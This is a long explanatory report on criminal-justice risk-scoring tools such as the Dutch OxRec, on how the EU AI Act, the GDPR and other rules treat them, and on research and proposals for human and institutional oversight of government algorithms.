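The government wants to bring OxRec back because it believes the tool improves efficiency and consistency. The services have promised to verify the software completely before restarting it, and they have commissioned the missing data protection assessment. They also plan an accountability document for each tool and a protocol for evaluating it. Rutte's letter contains no specific promise to retrain the model on Dutch data, although the recommendations the services accepted include retraining. Without it, even fully verified software would still use a formula developed for Swedish prisoners.

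Both state secretaries said they expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. By early October the update did not appear to be public, and there was no public sign that OxRec was back in use. During the pause, the services can collect evidence they have never had. If officers record a risk rating in every case while they work without the score, the services can compare those ratings with actual reoffending two years later, and with the scores a corrected OxRec would have given the same people.

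## The EU AI Act and other rules that require human oversight

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to OxRec only if OxRec counts as an AI system. The Act bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on the uses it classes as high-risk, and regulates the rest lightly. It goes further on risk scores than the rulings in Loomis and Ewert because it divides duties between developers and agencies before anyone goes to court. But most of those duties do not apply yet, and lawyers disagree about whether they will cover a simple formula.

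### Which justice tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 6 concerns law enforcement, which under the Act includes carrying out criminal penalties, so it applies to prison and probation services as well as police. It covers tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime (item a) or of offending or reoffending (item d). Point 8 concerns tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

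The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples for point 6, calls domestic violence assessments a "classic example" of item (a), a description that fits Spain's VioGén. Under item (d), it lists a score that police calculate for detained young suspects, and tools that probation officers, prisons and criminal courts use to predict reoffending. A judge's risk score therefore falls under point 6. For point 8, the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the examples of systems that draft judgments or select precedents to fit the facts. Software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges is not high-risk under that point.

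The Act exempts some systems from the high-risk class because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as checking that a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form. Risk scores do not qualify, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them or predict their behaviour.

### What Article 5 bans

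Article 5 bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since February 2025. It exempts tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

OxRec profiles people to predict crime, so to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid it looked at first sight like a banned system. The inspectorate concluded that OxRec was legal because the probation officer makes the final estimate and does not base it solely on profiling. The European Commission relies more on the facts of the case. In its examples, a conviction, or detention on suspicion of an offence, already links the person to a crime.

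These two reasons could lead to different results for an agency whose officers copy every score. The agency may be breaking the law if the officer's judgement is what makes the tool legal, but that judgement hardly matters if a conviction is enough. The Commission's approach is easier to apply, though it uses proof of a past crime to justify predicting a future one. It is weakest for detained suspects, some of whom have committed no crime.

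### Who owes which duty

| Who | Main duties or rights |
|---|---|
| Provider: whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name | Manage risks, check the data, keep documentation, test accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that people can oversee it (Articles 9 to 15) |
| Deployer: the agency that uses the system | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, and monitor the system (Article 26); assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) |
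| Supervisory authority | Check compliance and require corrections |
| Person affected | May ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (Article 86) |

This table leaves out frontline officials because the Act places its duties on organisations. Article 14 lists what officials must be able to do, but the provider and the agency have to make it possible.

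One organisation can be both provider and deployer. The Dutch probation services built Oxford's published formula into their own software, so they would probably count as both for OxRec. Checking the software would then be their legal duty, and they could not pass it to Oxford.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) report in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* that a draft Dutch law would make the data protection authority, not the justice inspectorate, the supervisor for high-risk uses. The data protection authority has less experience of prisons and probation than the inspectorate, which found OxRec's errors. The Act also bars supervisors from interfering with courts' judicial work, so a supervisor could examine a score but not a judge's reliance on it.

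The right to an explanation also has a gap. Article 86 applies to decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of a system's output, but in the Netherlands the probation service runs the tool and a judge decides. If a defendant asks for an explanation, the service could say that it made no decision, and the court could say that it used no AI system. Judges may interpret the article more broadly, but its wording allows this argument.

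### What a probation officer would need

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a probation officer, each would take something different:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults. The officer would need to know which people the developers tested the tool on, how often it is wrong and which factors it leaves out. To monitor it, the officer would also have to learn what later happened to the people assessed.
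- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. The officer would need practice on cases that the tool gets wrong, and a record of how often they change their own rating after seeing the score.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. The officer would need the probability, the distance to the next cut-off and the contribution of each factor.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or override its output. The officer would need time to look for other evidence, and managers who accept a well-reasoned departure even if the person later reoffends.
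- (e) Intervene or halt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The officer would need the name of someone with the power to suspend the tool, and a way to keep working without it.

Each of the Dutch tools provided only part of what item (c) requires. OxRec showed officers a percentage but not what each factor contributed, while the three tools for sexual offences showed the points for each question but no percentage. A provider could easily show both on one screen.

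Item (d) is harder to satisfy when an agency makes a tool compulsory. Dutch officers could disagree with OxRec but had to include its percentage in their reports. VioGén's earlier rule also seems hard to reconcile with a power to override, because it let police raise a risk level but not lower it. Spain could argue that the restriction was proportionate because it protected women.

Item (e) seems to have been written with machines in mind. An officer can ignore one score, but only the heads of the agency can stop a national tool. Much of the monitoring in item (a), such as catching OxRec's swapped formulas, is also beyond an officer working on single cases. Although Article 14 is about human oversight, an agency can meet parts of it only through institutional oversight.

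### Whether awareness prevents automation bias

Article 14 requires that officials be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it offers no evidence that awareness prevents the bias, and an official can know about a bias and still have it. Ben Green, who has surveyed oversight policies, makes a similar complaint about such rules in general. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far when it claims there is no evidence that human oversight reduces risk. Some American bail judges improved on an algorithm when they overrode it.

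The Dutch figures slightly support the doubters. Officers who assess men for sexual offences get about six months of special training, and the manuals for their three tools run to more than 560 pages. Yet their final judgement matched the tools' result in 82.1 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for OxRec, so better training did not produce more disagreement. These officers may have had less reason to disagree, because two of the tools ask them to rate things like hostility and impulsiveness, so the result already contains much of their own opinion.

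The best reply is that the Act does not rely on awareness alone. Article 14 describes oversight as protecting especially against risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. OxRec's wrong formulas would have broken the accuracy rules whether or not an officer noticed the errors. Article 14 also allows providers to build safeguards into the system. For example, a screen that hides the score until the officer has entered a rating could help even officers who have never heard of anchoring.

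The article does not expressly require anyone to measure whether the safeguards work. But it does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a supervisor could use that word to demand evidence, such as a test of how many planted errors officers catch.

A separate duty to train staff has become weaker. The inspectorate noted that agencies already had to ensure that staff understood the AI systems they used. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, now requires agencies only to take measures that support this understanding. Article 26's stricter requirement for trained overseers remains, but it applies only to high-risk systems and starts later.

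### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The legislators said that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

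Older tools get longer. Under the transitional rule, whose old and new wording appear side by side in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, the timing depends on when a tool came into use:

| Tool | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| First put into service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| In service earlier, with a significant design change on or after that date | From the change |
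| In service earlier, unchanged, and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The inspectorate expected the duties to bind OxRec from 2 August 2030. That date still holds because the amendment changed which tools count as old, but not the final deadline for public authorities. Article 5's ban has no grace period and already covers tools of any age.

The tools most likely to rest on outdated data get the most time to comply under the rule, which may also discourage agencies from fixing them. The inspectorate wants the Dutch services to retrain OxRec, and retraining could count as a significant design change. If the services retrain it before December 2027, they will probably keep their grace period, but if they retrain it in 2028, the full duties could apply at once. An agency that misses the December 2027 date therefore has a reason to leave an old model unchanged until 2030.

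The Omnibus removes one obstacle to checking for discrimination by letting agencies that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, but only where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The Act previously gave this permission only to providers. Without such data, the Dutch services could hardly have tested whether OxRec's neighbourhood score worked against people with a migration background.

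### Is a fixed formula an AI system?

These duties apply only if the tool is an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, that can influence its surroundings. The Dutch probation services said that OxRec did not qualify because it does not keep learning. The inspectorate rejects this argument, as do Bijlsma and colleagues, because under the definition a system "may" adapt but does not have to.

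It is harder to establish whether OxRec "infers" anything, but the inspectorate argues in an appendix to its report that it does. The developers' Swedish data were labelled with whether and when each prisoner reoffended, and a computer worked out how strongly each factor was related to reoffending. This is supervised machine learning, even though the method, Cox regression, dates from the 1970s. The inspectorate also argues that OxRec has enough autonomy because it calculates the risk without human involvement once an officer has entered the answers.

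Bijlsma and colleagues, who include specialists in criminal law, AI and forensic psychiatry, find this plausible but less certain than the inspectorate suggests. They consider two objections:

1. The Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec combines many factors, and no rule of thumb could reproduce its results, so this exclusion probably does not help.
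2. In Cox regression, people choose the factors and how they fit together, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can discover for itself that, say, young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. A court could decide that only the second kind of system infers.

The second objection is stronger, but the article itself points out that naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists still call it machine learning. The label often depends on whether the user wants to explain something or predict it, and OxRec is meant to predict. The Commission has also told members of the European Parliament that the Act does not explicitly exclude statistical methods. The inspectorate therefore seems to have the better reading of the current text, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle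 the question.

The inspectorate held, less convincingly, that the other Dutch tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, are not AI systems because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that these tools also rest on statistical research. The exception for human-made rules seems meant for things like a database filter that finds last month's customers. If the inspectorate is right, a developer could perhaps fit a model by computer, round the weights to whole points by hand and claim that a person wrote the rules. Because an AI system must be machine-based, a tool that officers fill in on paper would not count as one even if it used the same formula as a computerised tool.

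The inspectorate's distinction also has little to do with which tool most needs checking. It would include OxRec, which researchers had validated on Dutch data, and exclude STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which apparently no one had validated on such data.

Bijlsma and colleagues describe a dilemma for the courts over how to define AI. A broad definition could turn the Act into a law on statistics, with unpredictable effects on schools, banks and hospitals, but a narrow one would leave many criminal risk scores unregulated, although Annex III lists this use as high-risk. A broad definition may do less damage than this suggests, because the heavy duties apply only to uses on the high-risk lists, so a school that calculates average marks would still have few duties.

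New guidance has not resolved this. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) explain when an AI system is high-risk, a question that arises only if a tool is an AI system. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

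### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The problem of definition does not arise under older European rules, which apply to any automated processing of personal data. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example, when a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive sets a similar rule for police, prosecutors and bodies that carry out sentences. National law may authorise such decisions only with safeguards, which must include the right to human intervention.

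A European copy of Louisiana's parole rule would probably fail that test, because the parole board has no power to intervene.

Most European tools avoid these rules because an official makes the final decision. The Dutch data protection authority, in advice that the inspectorate quotes, says that to contribute enough to the decision, officials must understand how the automated process works and be able to judge whether its result is right in the particular case. Dutch officers using OxRec would have struggled to meet this standard for a client with psychosis.

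In 2023 the Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that it had only supplied a number, while the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had not formally made the decision.

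Defendants face a similar gap when a probation service calculates a score and a judge passes sentence. If judges drew strongly on OxRec, the SCHUFA reasoning could make the probation service responsible for an automated decision. But a poor SCHUFA score led to refusal in almost every case, whereas a judge also weighs the offence, and a probation officer adds a judgement before the score reaches court. Even if judges' decisions usually agreed with the score, that would not prove they relied strongly on it, so a court would need evidence of how often the score changed the decision.

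These rules also treat human involvement differently from the AI Act. Once an official contributes enough to a decision, the special protection against automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, even if the official judges badly. The AI Act still requires the agency to provide competent people and monitor the tool.

### The Council of Europe, Britain and the United States

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation in October 2024. It covers this field more directly than the AI Act does. It calls for technology that assists staff without replacing them, and for a right to have a human review decisions. It also extends to countries outside the EU, including Britain, but it is not legally binding.

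Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions that the country had inherited from the EU. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they inform the person, allow a challenge and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, and similar rules cover police and other law enforcement bodies. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. If a custody officer approved every HART label within seconds, that involvement might not count as meaningful, but the Act does not specify how much thought is enough.

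In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a route of appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. An agency can also argue that a score was only one reason among several, and therefore not a "principal basis" for a decision.

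The memorandum could cover a risk tool in federal prisons, but it does not bind courts or state governments, so Wisconsin's sentencing judges, Kentucky's pretrial officers and Louisiana's parole board can keep using their scores without meeting its requirements.

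## Proposals for institutional safeguards

The rules in Europe and the United States mostly rely on officials to catch a tool's mistakes. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that officials usually can't, and that relying on them makes poor tools easier to adopt. He would require agencies to prove that oversight works before they use a tool. Other researchers have proposed ways to divide up the checks once a tool is in use.

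### What 41 policies ask of officials

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines, court rulings and tool manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms, and sorted them by what they require:

| Requirement | Policies | Where it appears | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions made "solely" by computer | 20 | Laws and bills, including the GDPR | A token human step is enough to escape the rule |
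| Human discretion | 14 | Mostly documents on American risk tools, including the Loomis and Malenchik rulings | People often reject good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Mostly official guidance | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

As in Europe, the ban on solely automated decisions changes little in criminal justice. Twelve of these laws also let people ask for a human review after a decision. But people have to know about this right, and the decision may already have harmed them by the time they use it.

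The policies on "meaningful" input generally expect an official to be free to disagree with the tool, to understand it, and to weigh other evidence. Green cites experiments that cast doubt on all three expectations. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more, and in one study people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors. Automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the computer. These results are still a weak reason to keep a tool's formula secret, because an auditor or defence lawyer may use it well even if a busy official does not.

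### The Green and Chen experiments

Some of Green's evidence comes from two experiments he ran with Yiling Chen at Harvard. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 American defendants released before trial. The tool used age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Its AUC was 0.67, about the same as that of tools used in real courts.

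In June 2018, researchers recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 554 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks each read profiles of 25 defendants, drawn from a pool of 500, and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or commit a crime before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk assessment tool's estimate. This produced 13,850 predictions about defendants whose later conduct was already on record.

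Participants earned more for accurate predictions. The reward for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who predicted a 30 per cent chance of a violation scored 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not. Under this formula, people do best on average by giving their honest estimate.

To measure how far the tool swayed people, Green and Chen compared the average predictions about the same defendant:

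influence = (average with the score − average without it) / (tool's estimate − average without it)

The tool's influence was the share of the gap between its estimate and people's own that closed when people saw the score. If people estimated 30 per cent without the score and 40 with it, and the tool's estimate was 50, the influence was 0.5. When the tool's estimate was higher than people's own, its influence was 25.9 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. With the same initial gap, a score that raised the estimate for a white defendant by 10 points would raise it by about 12.6 points for a Black defendant. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to go above the tool's estimate when the defendant was Black.

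People also judged their own performance poorly. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their opinion of the tool's accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy.

In their second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting the score, for loans as well as pretrial release. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate, but none enabled them to tell when to rely on the tool, and racial bias appeared with all of the versions.

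Summaries of this work use different comparisons, so they differ on whether scores improved accuracy. People with a score predicted better than people without one, but worse than the score alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that seeing the score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants. Oversight policies expect people to improve on the tool by correcting it, but the people in this work did not.

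People can respond to a score unevenly by race and still end up with a smaller racial gap in errors than if they had simply followed it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports a later experiment in which some people received advice only in selected cases. Every group of people tested, including this one, had smaller gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants than the algorithm did, although the people knew each defendant's race and the algorithm did not. Part of the improvement with selective advice had a drawback, because people in that group missed more of the Black defendants who went on to break the terms of release.

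### How far this applies to judges

Besides race and gender, the profiles in the first experiment contained only the five facts that the tool had already used. Participants saw no police report, heard from no defence lawyer and were not told about a defendant's job or illness. The experiment therefore shows that people do badly when they reweigh facts a formula has already used, but not whether they would do better with facts the formula lacks. Judges have such facts, along with much irrelevant detail that may mislead them.

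American judges also depart from scores often, and the scores have changed their decisions only modestly. Green considers many of these departures harmful because judges tended to overrule recommendations for release, and did so more often for Black defendants. But according to a result published after Green's article, the Dane County judge imposed needless cash bail less often than the tool would have. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a tool's errors.

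His claim that the vast majority of the evidence is against human oversight is therefore too strong when applied to judges. The more modest claim, that an agency should not assume its officials will catch errors, is well supported. Some officials correct a tool's errors and others make its results worse, and an agency can't know which kind it employs until it checks.

Scores may also change how officials weigh risk against other considerations. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight after seeing a score. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk about Green's work with Chen, also reports that scores made participants more averse to risk. A sentencing judge who reacted this way might give less thought to blame or rehabilitation, even without deferring to the score.

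### Who takes the blame

Green also objects that a promise of human oversight protects the agency. Officials can praise a tool as more objective than people, then answer critics who point to its errors by saying that a person makes the final decision.

Green's clearest example concerns facial recognition. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after the software matched him to the wrong face. The companies behind it blamed the officers, and the police chief called the investigation "sloppy" and said that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to use the software. Green would still hold frontline staff accountable for any checking they could reasonably have been expected to do.

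In the Netherlands, the state secretary cited officers' own judgement as a reason why nobody could count the people harmed by OxRec's errors. That judgement was supposed to be a safeguard, but it had failed to catch the errors and also made the harm harder to establish.

Green adds that even perfect oversight would help to legitimise tools that are unjust in themselves. This argument will persuade only people who already object to such tools. Anyone who thinks risk scores are acceptable in principle will see it as a success when a tool gains public trust because officials catch its mistakes.

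### Green's two-stage test

Green calls his alternative institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify a tool in writing, then get the justification approved in public before using the tool. The written case would have to cover four things:

1. Whether the use is so objectionable that no safeguard could make it acceptable.
2. How much discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the tool is. A trustworthy tool is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests for the task. The tests should be stricter where errors do more harm.
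3. Whether people can oversee the tool. Developers would run experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use it.
4. How the agency will monitor officials' use of the tool after launch, including any racial pattern in overrides.

The second item determines the starting point:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | People decide, unless rigorous research shows that the tool helps them | People decide without the tool |
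| More trustworthy tool | Mainly the tool decides | People decide, unless rigorous research shows that the tool helps them |

Under Green's proposal, COMPAS would probably fail as the Wisconsin judge used it to sentence Loomis, because its weights were secret, nobody had validated it in the state, and sentencing requires a great deal of discretion. The Public Safety Assessment has a published formula, but bail decisions also involve discretion and the Dane County trial found no clear improvement, so Green's default would be not to give it to the judge.

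For the public stage, Green cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires any city department seeking surveillance technology to publish a report on the technology's uses, effects and management. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and then approves or rejects the plan. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it dealt with them. Courts can then examine whether the agency took the comments seriously.

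### Cost, delay and the alternative

An early experiment need not be expensive. Green and Chen finished theirs within a week and paid participants an average of $3.54, or about $2,000 in total, not counting the researchers' own time. They used old cases with known outcomes, so they did not have to wait long for results. Tests with judges or probation officers would cost more, and a field trial can take years. The larger expense is monitoring the tool after launch, which Durham's police said they could not afford. An agency that cannot pay for an early experiment probably cannot pay for this monitoring either.

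Green's test is vaguer about what counts as success. He asks whether a tool "improves" decisions and lets the meaning of that word depend on the context. The participants in his experiments would pass if they only had to predict better than people without a score, but fail if they had to recognize when the score was wrong. Unless the agency has to name its measure before the experiment, it can wait for the results and choose a measure it passed.

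Public approval does not guarantee a good rule. Louisiana's legislature, for example, voted for the bar on parole, and prisoners have little political influence. Green would presumably answer that the evidence has to come first. But he gives the final decision to an elected body, which can read unfavourable evidence and vote for the tool anyway.

The most serious objection to Green's test is that officials will still have to judge risk if the agency rejects the tool. Kent and colleagues argue that critics of algorithms often forget this. Unaided judgement is also biased and inaccurate, and its errors are harder to measure. They think a tool that is even slightly more reliable and fair may be the lesser evil. Green's test lets the existing practice continue without evidence to support it.

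Kent and colleagues do not fully answer Green, however. They rely on studies in which tools predicted better than people, but an agency is usually choosing between officials with a score and officials without one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat prediction and decision-making as separate questions, because a tool can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions. The fairest test would first measure how well officials perform without the tool, then judge the tool against that baseline. Green's approach also leaves room for other reforms, since an agency that rejects a tool can still limit officials' discretion through rules and supervision.

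### Duties for developers, buyers and committees

Kent and colleagues start from the position that an imperfect tool is often better than none, and ask who should look after it. Their paper grew out of a working group of academics and police, 13 of whom met in Oxford in November 2024, while five others contributed separately. They divide responsibility among three roles:

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
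| Tool developer | Disclose the value choices in the tool, such as which errors it tolerates and which factors it uses; report its accuracy at every possible cut-off |
| Decision-maker, such as a chief constable | Demand independent validation and pay for it if none exists; insist on access to the source code; avoid needlessly long questionnaires |
| Oversight committee | Track accuracy by group, later outcomes, and the rate and direction of overrides; collect staff feedback; check whether the population has changed; require retraining when the tool drifts |

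Some evidence supports independent validation. An outside evaluation of the police's Active Risk Management System for sex offenders found problems that internal monitoring had missed. Forces trained their staff inconsistently, for example, and officers had trouble applying the tool to people with learning disabilities.

Long questionnaires tire staff, who then fill them in badly. In one study, probation officers described OASys, the main assessment in England and Wales, as "the worst tax form you've ever seen". COMPAS collects data on 22 scales, although research often finds that age and sex are among the strongest predictors.

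The power to require retraining is useful but risky. Suppose police visit high-risk people every week and the visits prevent many offences. These people will then offend less than the tool predicted. A model retrained on the new data could lower their scores, and the police might stop the visits that had prevented the offences. A committee therefore needs to know what officials did with each score before it orders a new model. Kent and colleagues note that some randomised designs could separate people's underlying risk from the effect of the intervention, but would be expensive.

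These duties should also apply to tools not designed for prediction. British police use a questionnaire called DASH to structure conversations with victims of domestic abuse, but the resulting grade determines who gets specialist help. In one study, officers' predictions based on it were not much better than chance. Louisiana's TIGER similarly began as a guide for counselling and was later used to bar people from parole. A review held only at purchase would miss such a change in use.

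Publishing the formula for a risk score can conflict with police work, because people who know what triggers a high rating might conceal those facts. This worry is reasonable for questions about current behaviour, but much less so for age or past convictions. Where it applies, the police could show the full formula to a committee without publishing it.

The group also sees a growing case for a UK national body that would evaluate tools independently and set minimum standards. This would help police forces that cannot check a tool themselves. In describing its members, the group mentions no one whom the police had scored, and its paper is mainly about using tools responsibly. The community members who met to discuss police AI in Britain also asked whether officials should predict a person's offending at all.

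### What falls to the frontline official

None of the three roles belongs to the officer, judge or probation worker who acts on a score. "Decision-maker" in the paper normally means the person who chooses the tool. Still, several of its recommendations depend on frontline staff. They have to:

- treat the score as a rate for a group of similar people, not a forecast about one person
- combine it with what they know about the case
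- leave it alone if their only reason for changing it is a factor it already includes
- write down the reason for any override
- report problems with the tool.

Officials can do little of this unless others give them a plain-language list of the tool's factors, training in probabilities, and time to look for other evidence. If a police force provides none of these and an officer misuses the score, the force is mostly at fault.

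### When may an official depart from a score?

Kent and colleagues compare Slobogin's argument against overriding a well-validated score with the view of Fazel and colleagues, who treat scores as an aid to professional judgement. Guay and Parent found that overrides made predictions worse overall. This does not settle the disagreement, because their study averaged all overrides and so cannot show whether the well-founded ones helped.

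If a tool leaves out an important factor, Green would instead add it or stop using the tool. That works for common factors such as drug misuse but not for rare ones, because a developer may find too few similar cases in the data to estimate a reliable weight.

Kent and colleagues take a middle position, in which an official may depart from the score only for specific circumstances that the tool does not capture, and must record why. Two invented cases show the difference. In both, the tool counts age, convictions, employment and drug misuse.

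In one example of a permitted override, a man of 45 with a long record of burglary scores high. Since his last offence, a stroke has left him unable to walk without help. The tool has no question about physical health, and his condition clearly limits his ability to break into houses. His probation officer lowers the rating to medium, attaches the hospital letter and sets a date to review the decision in case he recovers.

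An officer who overrides a risk score may count the same facts twice. For example, a man of 21 with six convictions scores medium, with a 35 per cent risk, and his officer raises the rating to high because he is "young, with a terrible record". But the 35 per cent is already an estimate for people of his age with similar records. By raising the rating, the officer assumes that youth and convictions matter more for this man than for others in the data, and gives no reason why they should.

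Many cases fall between these two. The tool may record whether someone misuses drugs but not whether the problem became much worse last month. The score then covers part of the officer's concern, and nobody can say exactly how much. An officer could reasonably make a small change for the recent worsening, as long as the note describes what is new, not just drug use in general.

Some disagreements can be resolved without overriding the risk rating. If someone entered the wrong number of convictions, the officer should correct the entry and run the tool again. If a judge accepts that a defendant is high risk but thinks prison is too harsh for the offence, the disagreement is about punishment and the rating can stay the same. A form with separate boxes for the rating and the decision would help distinguish these reasons.

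### Three layers in a probation service

The framework by Gaube and colleagues has real-time, systemic and compliance layers. They designed it for AI in general, but it fits a probation service well:

| Layer | Who does the work | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The probation officer, with a senior colleague for doubtful cases | One person's answers, score and circumstances, before the advice goes to court | Correct an answer or change the rating |
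| Systemic | A named team of analysts and software staff | Scores compared with later offences, overrides, and the code after every update | Repair or retrain the tool, or redesign the screen and the training |
| Compliance | A legal officer in the service and an outside inspectorate | Whether the service meets its legal and contractual duties | Demand corrections, and suspend the tool if they have the power |

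Gaube and colleagues argue that any of these people can notice a fault only if the relevant information is available and they spot it and interpret it correctly. To act on the fault, they need authority, skill and a practical way to intervene. Probation officers lacked the information to notice OxRec's swapped formulas because they never saw the calculation. Software staff could have compared the code with the published formula, but nobody had given them that task. Gaube and colleagues insist that such tasks be assigned explicitly, because oversight does not happen by itself.

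Staff at each layer also need a way to pass on warnings. An officer may notice that several detained clients with long criminal records have surprisingly low scores. She cannot repair the software, but she can report the pattern to the analysts, who can test some cases by hand. If they find a fault, the legal officer can warn the courts while the analysts repair it. To trace the affected advice, the service would need the records that were missing in the Dutch case, above all the rating each officer gave before the score appeared.

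One person may work in more than one layer, and two people in the same layer may each assume that the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two designated overseers when they applied their template to hiring. A probation service that asks both an officer and a senior colleague to approve each report could have the same problem unless it specifies what each must check.

### Tested and untested proposals

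| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Ask officials for their own rating before showing the score | Laboratory studies that Green cites suggest that it helps |
| Show the score only in selected cases | A laboratory experiment found smaller racial gaps in errors than the algorithm's own |
| Test a tool on real decisions at random | Dane County did this and found no clear benefit from the score |
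| Evaluate tools independently | Outside reviews found faults in the Active Risk Management System and OxRec |
| Require public approval before adoption | Cambridge has such a rule for surveillance technology; Green gives no evidence of its effects |
| Allow overrides only for facts the tool omits, with reasons | Kent and colleagues cite no trial of this rule |
| Organise oversight in three layers | Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on criminal justice |

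The exercises by Gaube and colleagues showed that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that it prevents harm, which is the framework's own definition of effective oversight. There is also no test of whether British police forces that use the ALGO-CARE checklist make better decisions.

The override rule would be among the easiest to test. A probation service could take several hundred old cases with known outcomes and give officers the scores and full case notes. Half the officers, chosen at random, would follow the rule, and the others would override scores as they liked. If the rule works, the first group should make fewer overrides, and a larger share of them should prove right. Old cases would again leave out people who had stayed in custody, but the service would have some evidence about its own staff before the rule affected anyone's liberty.
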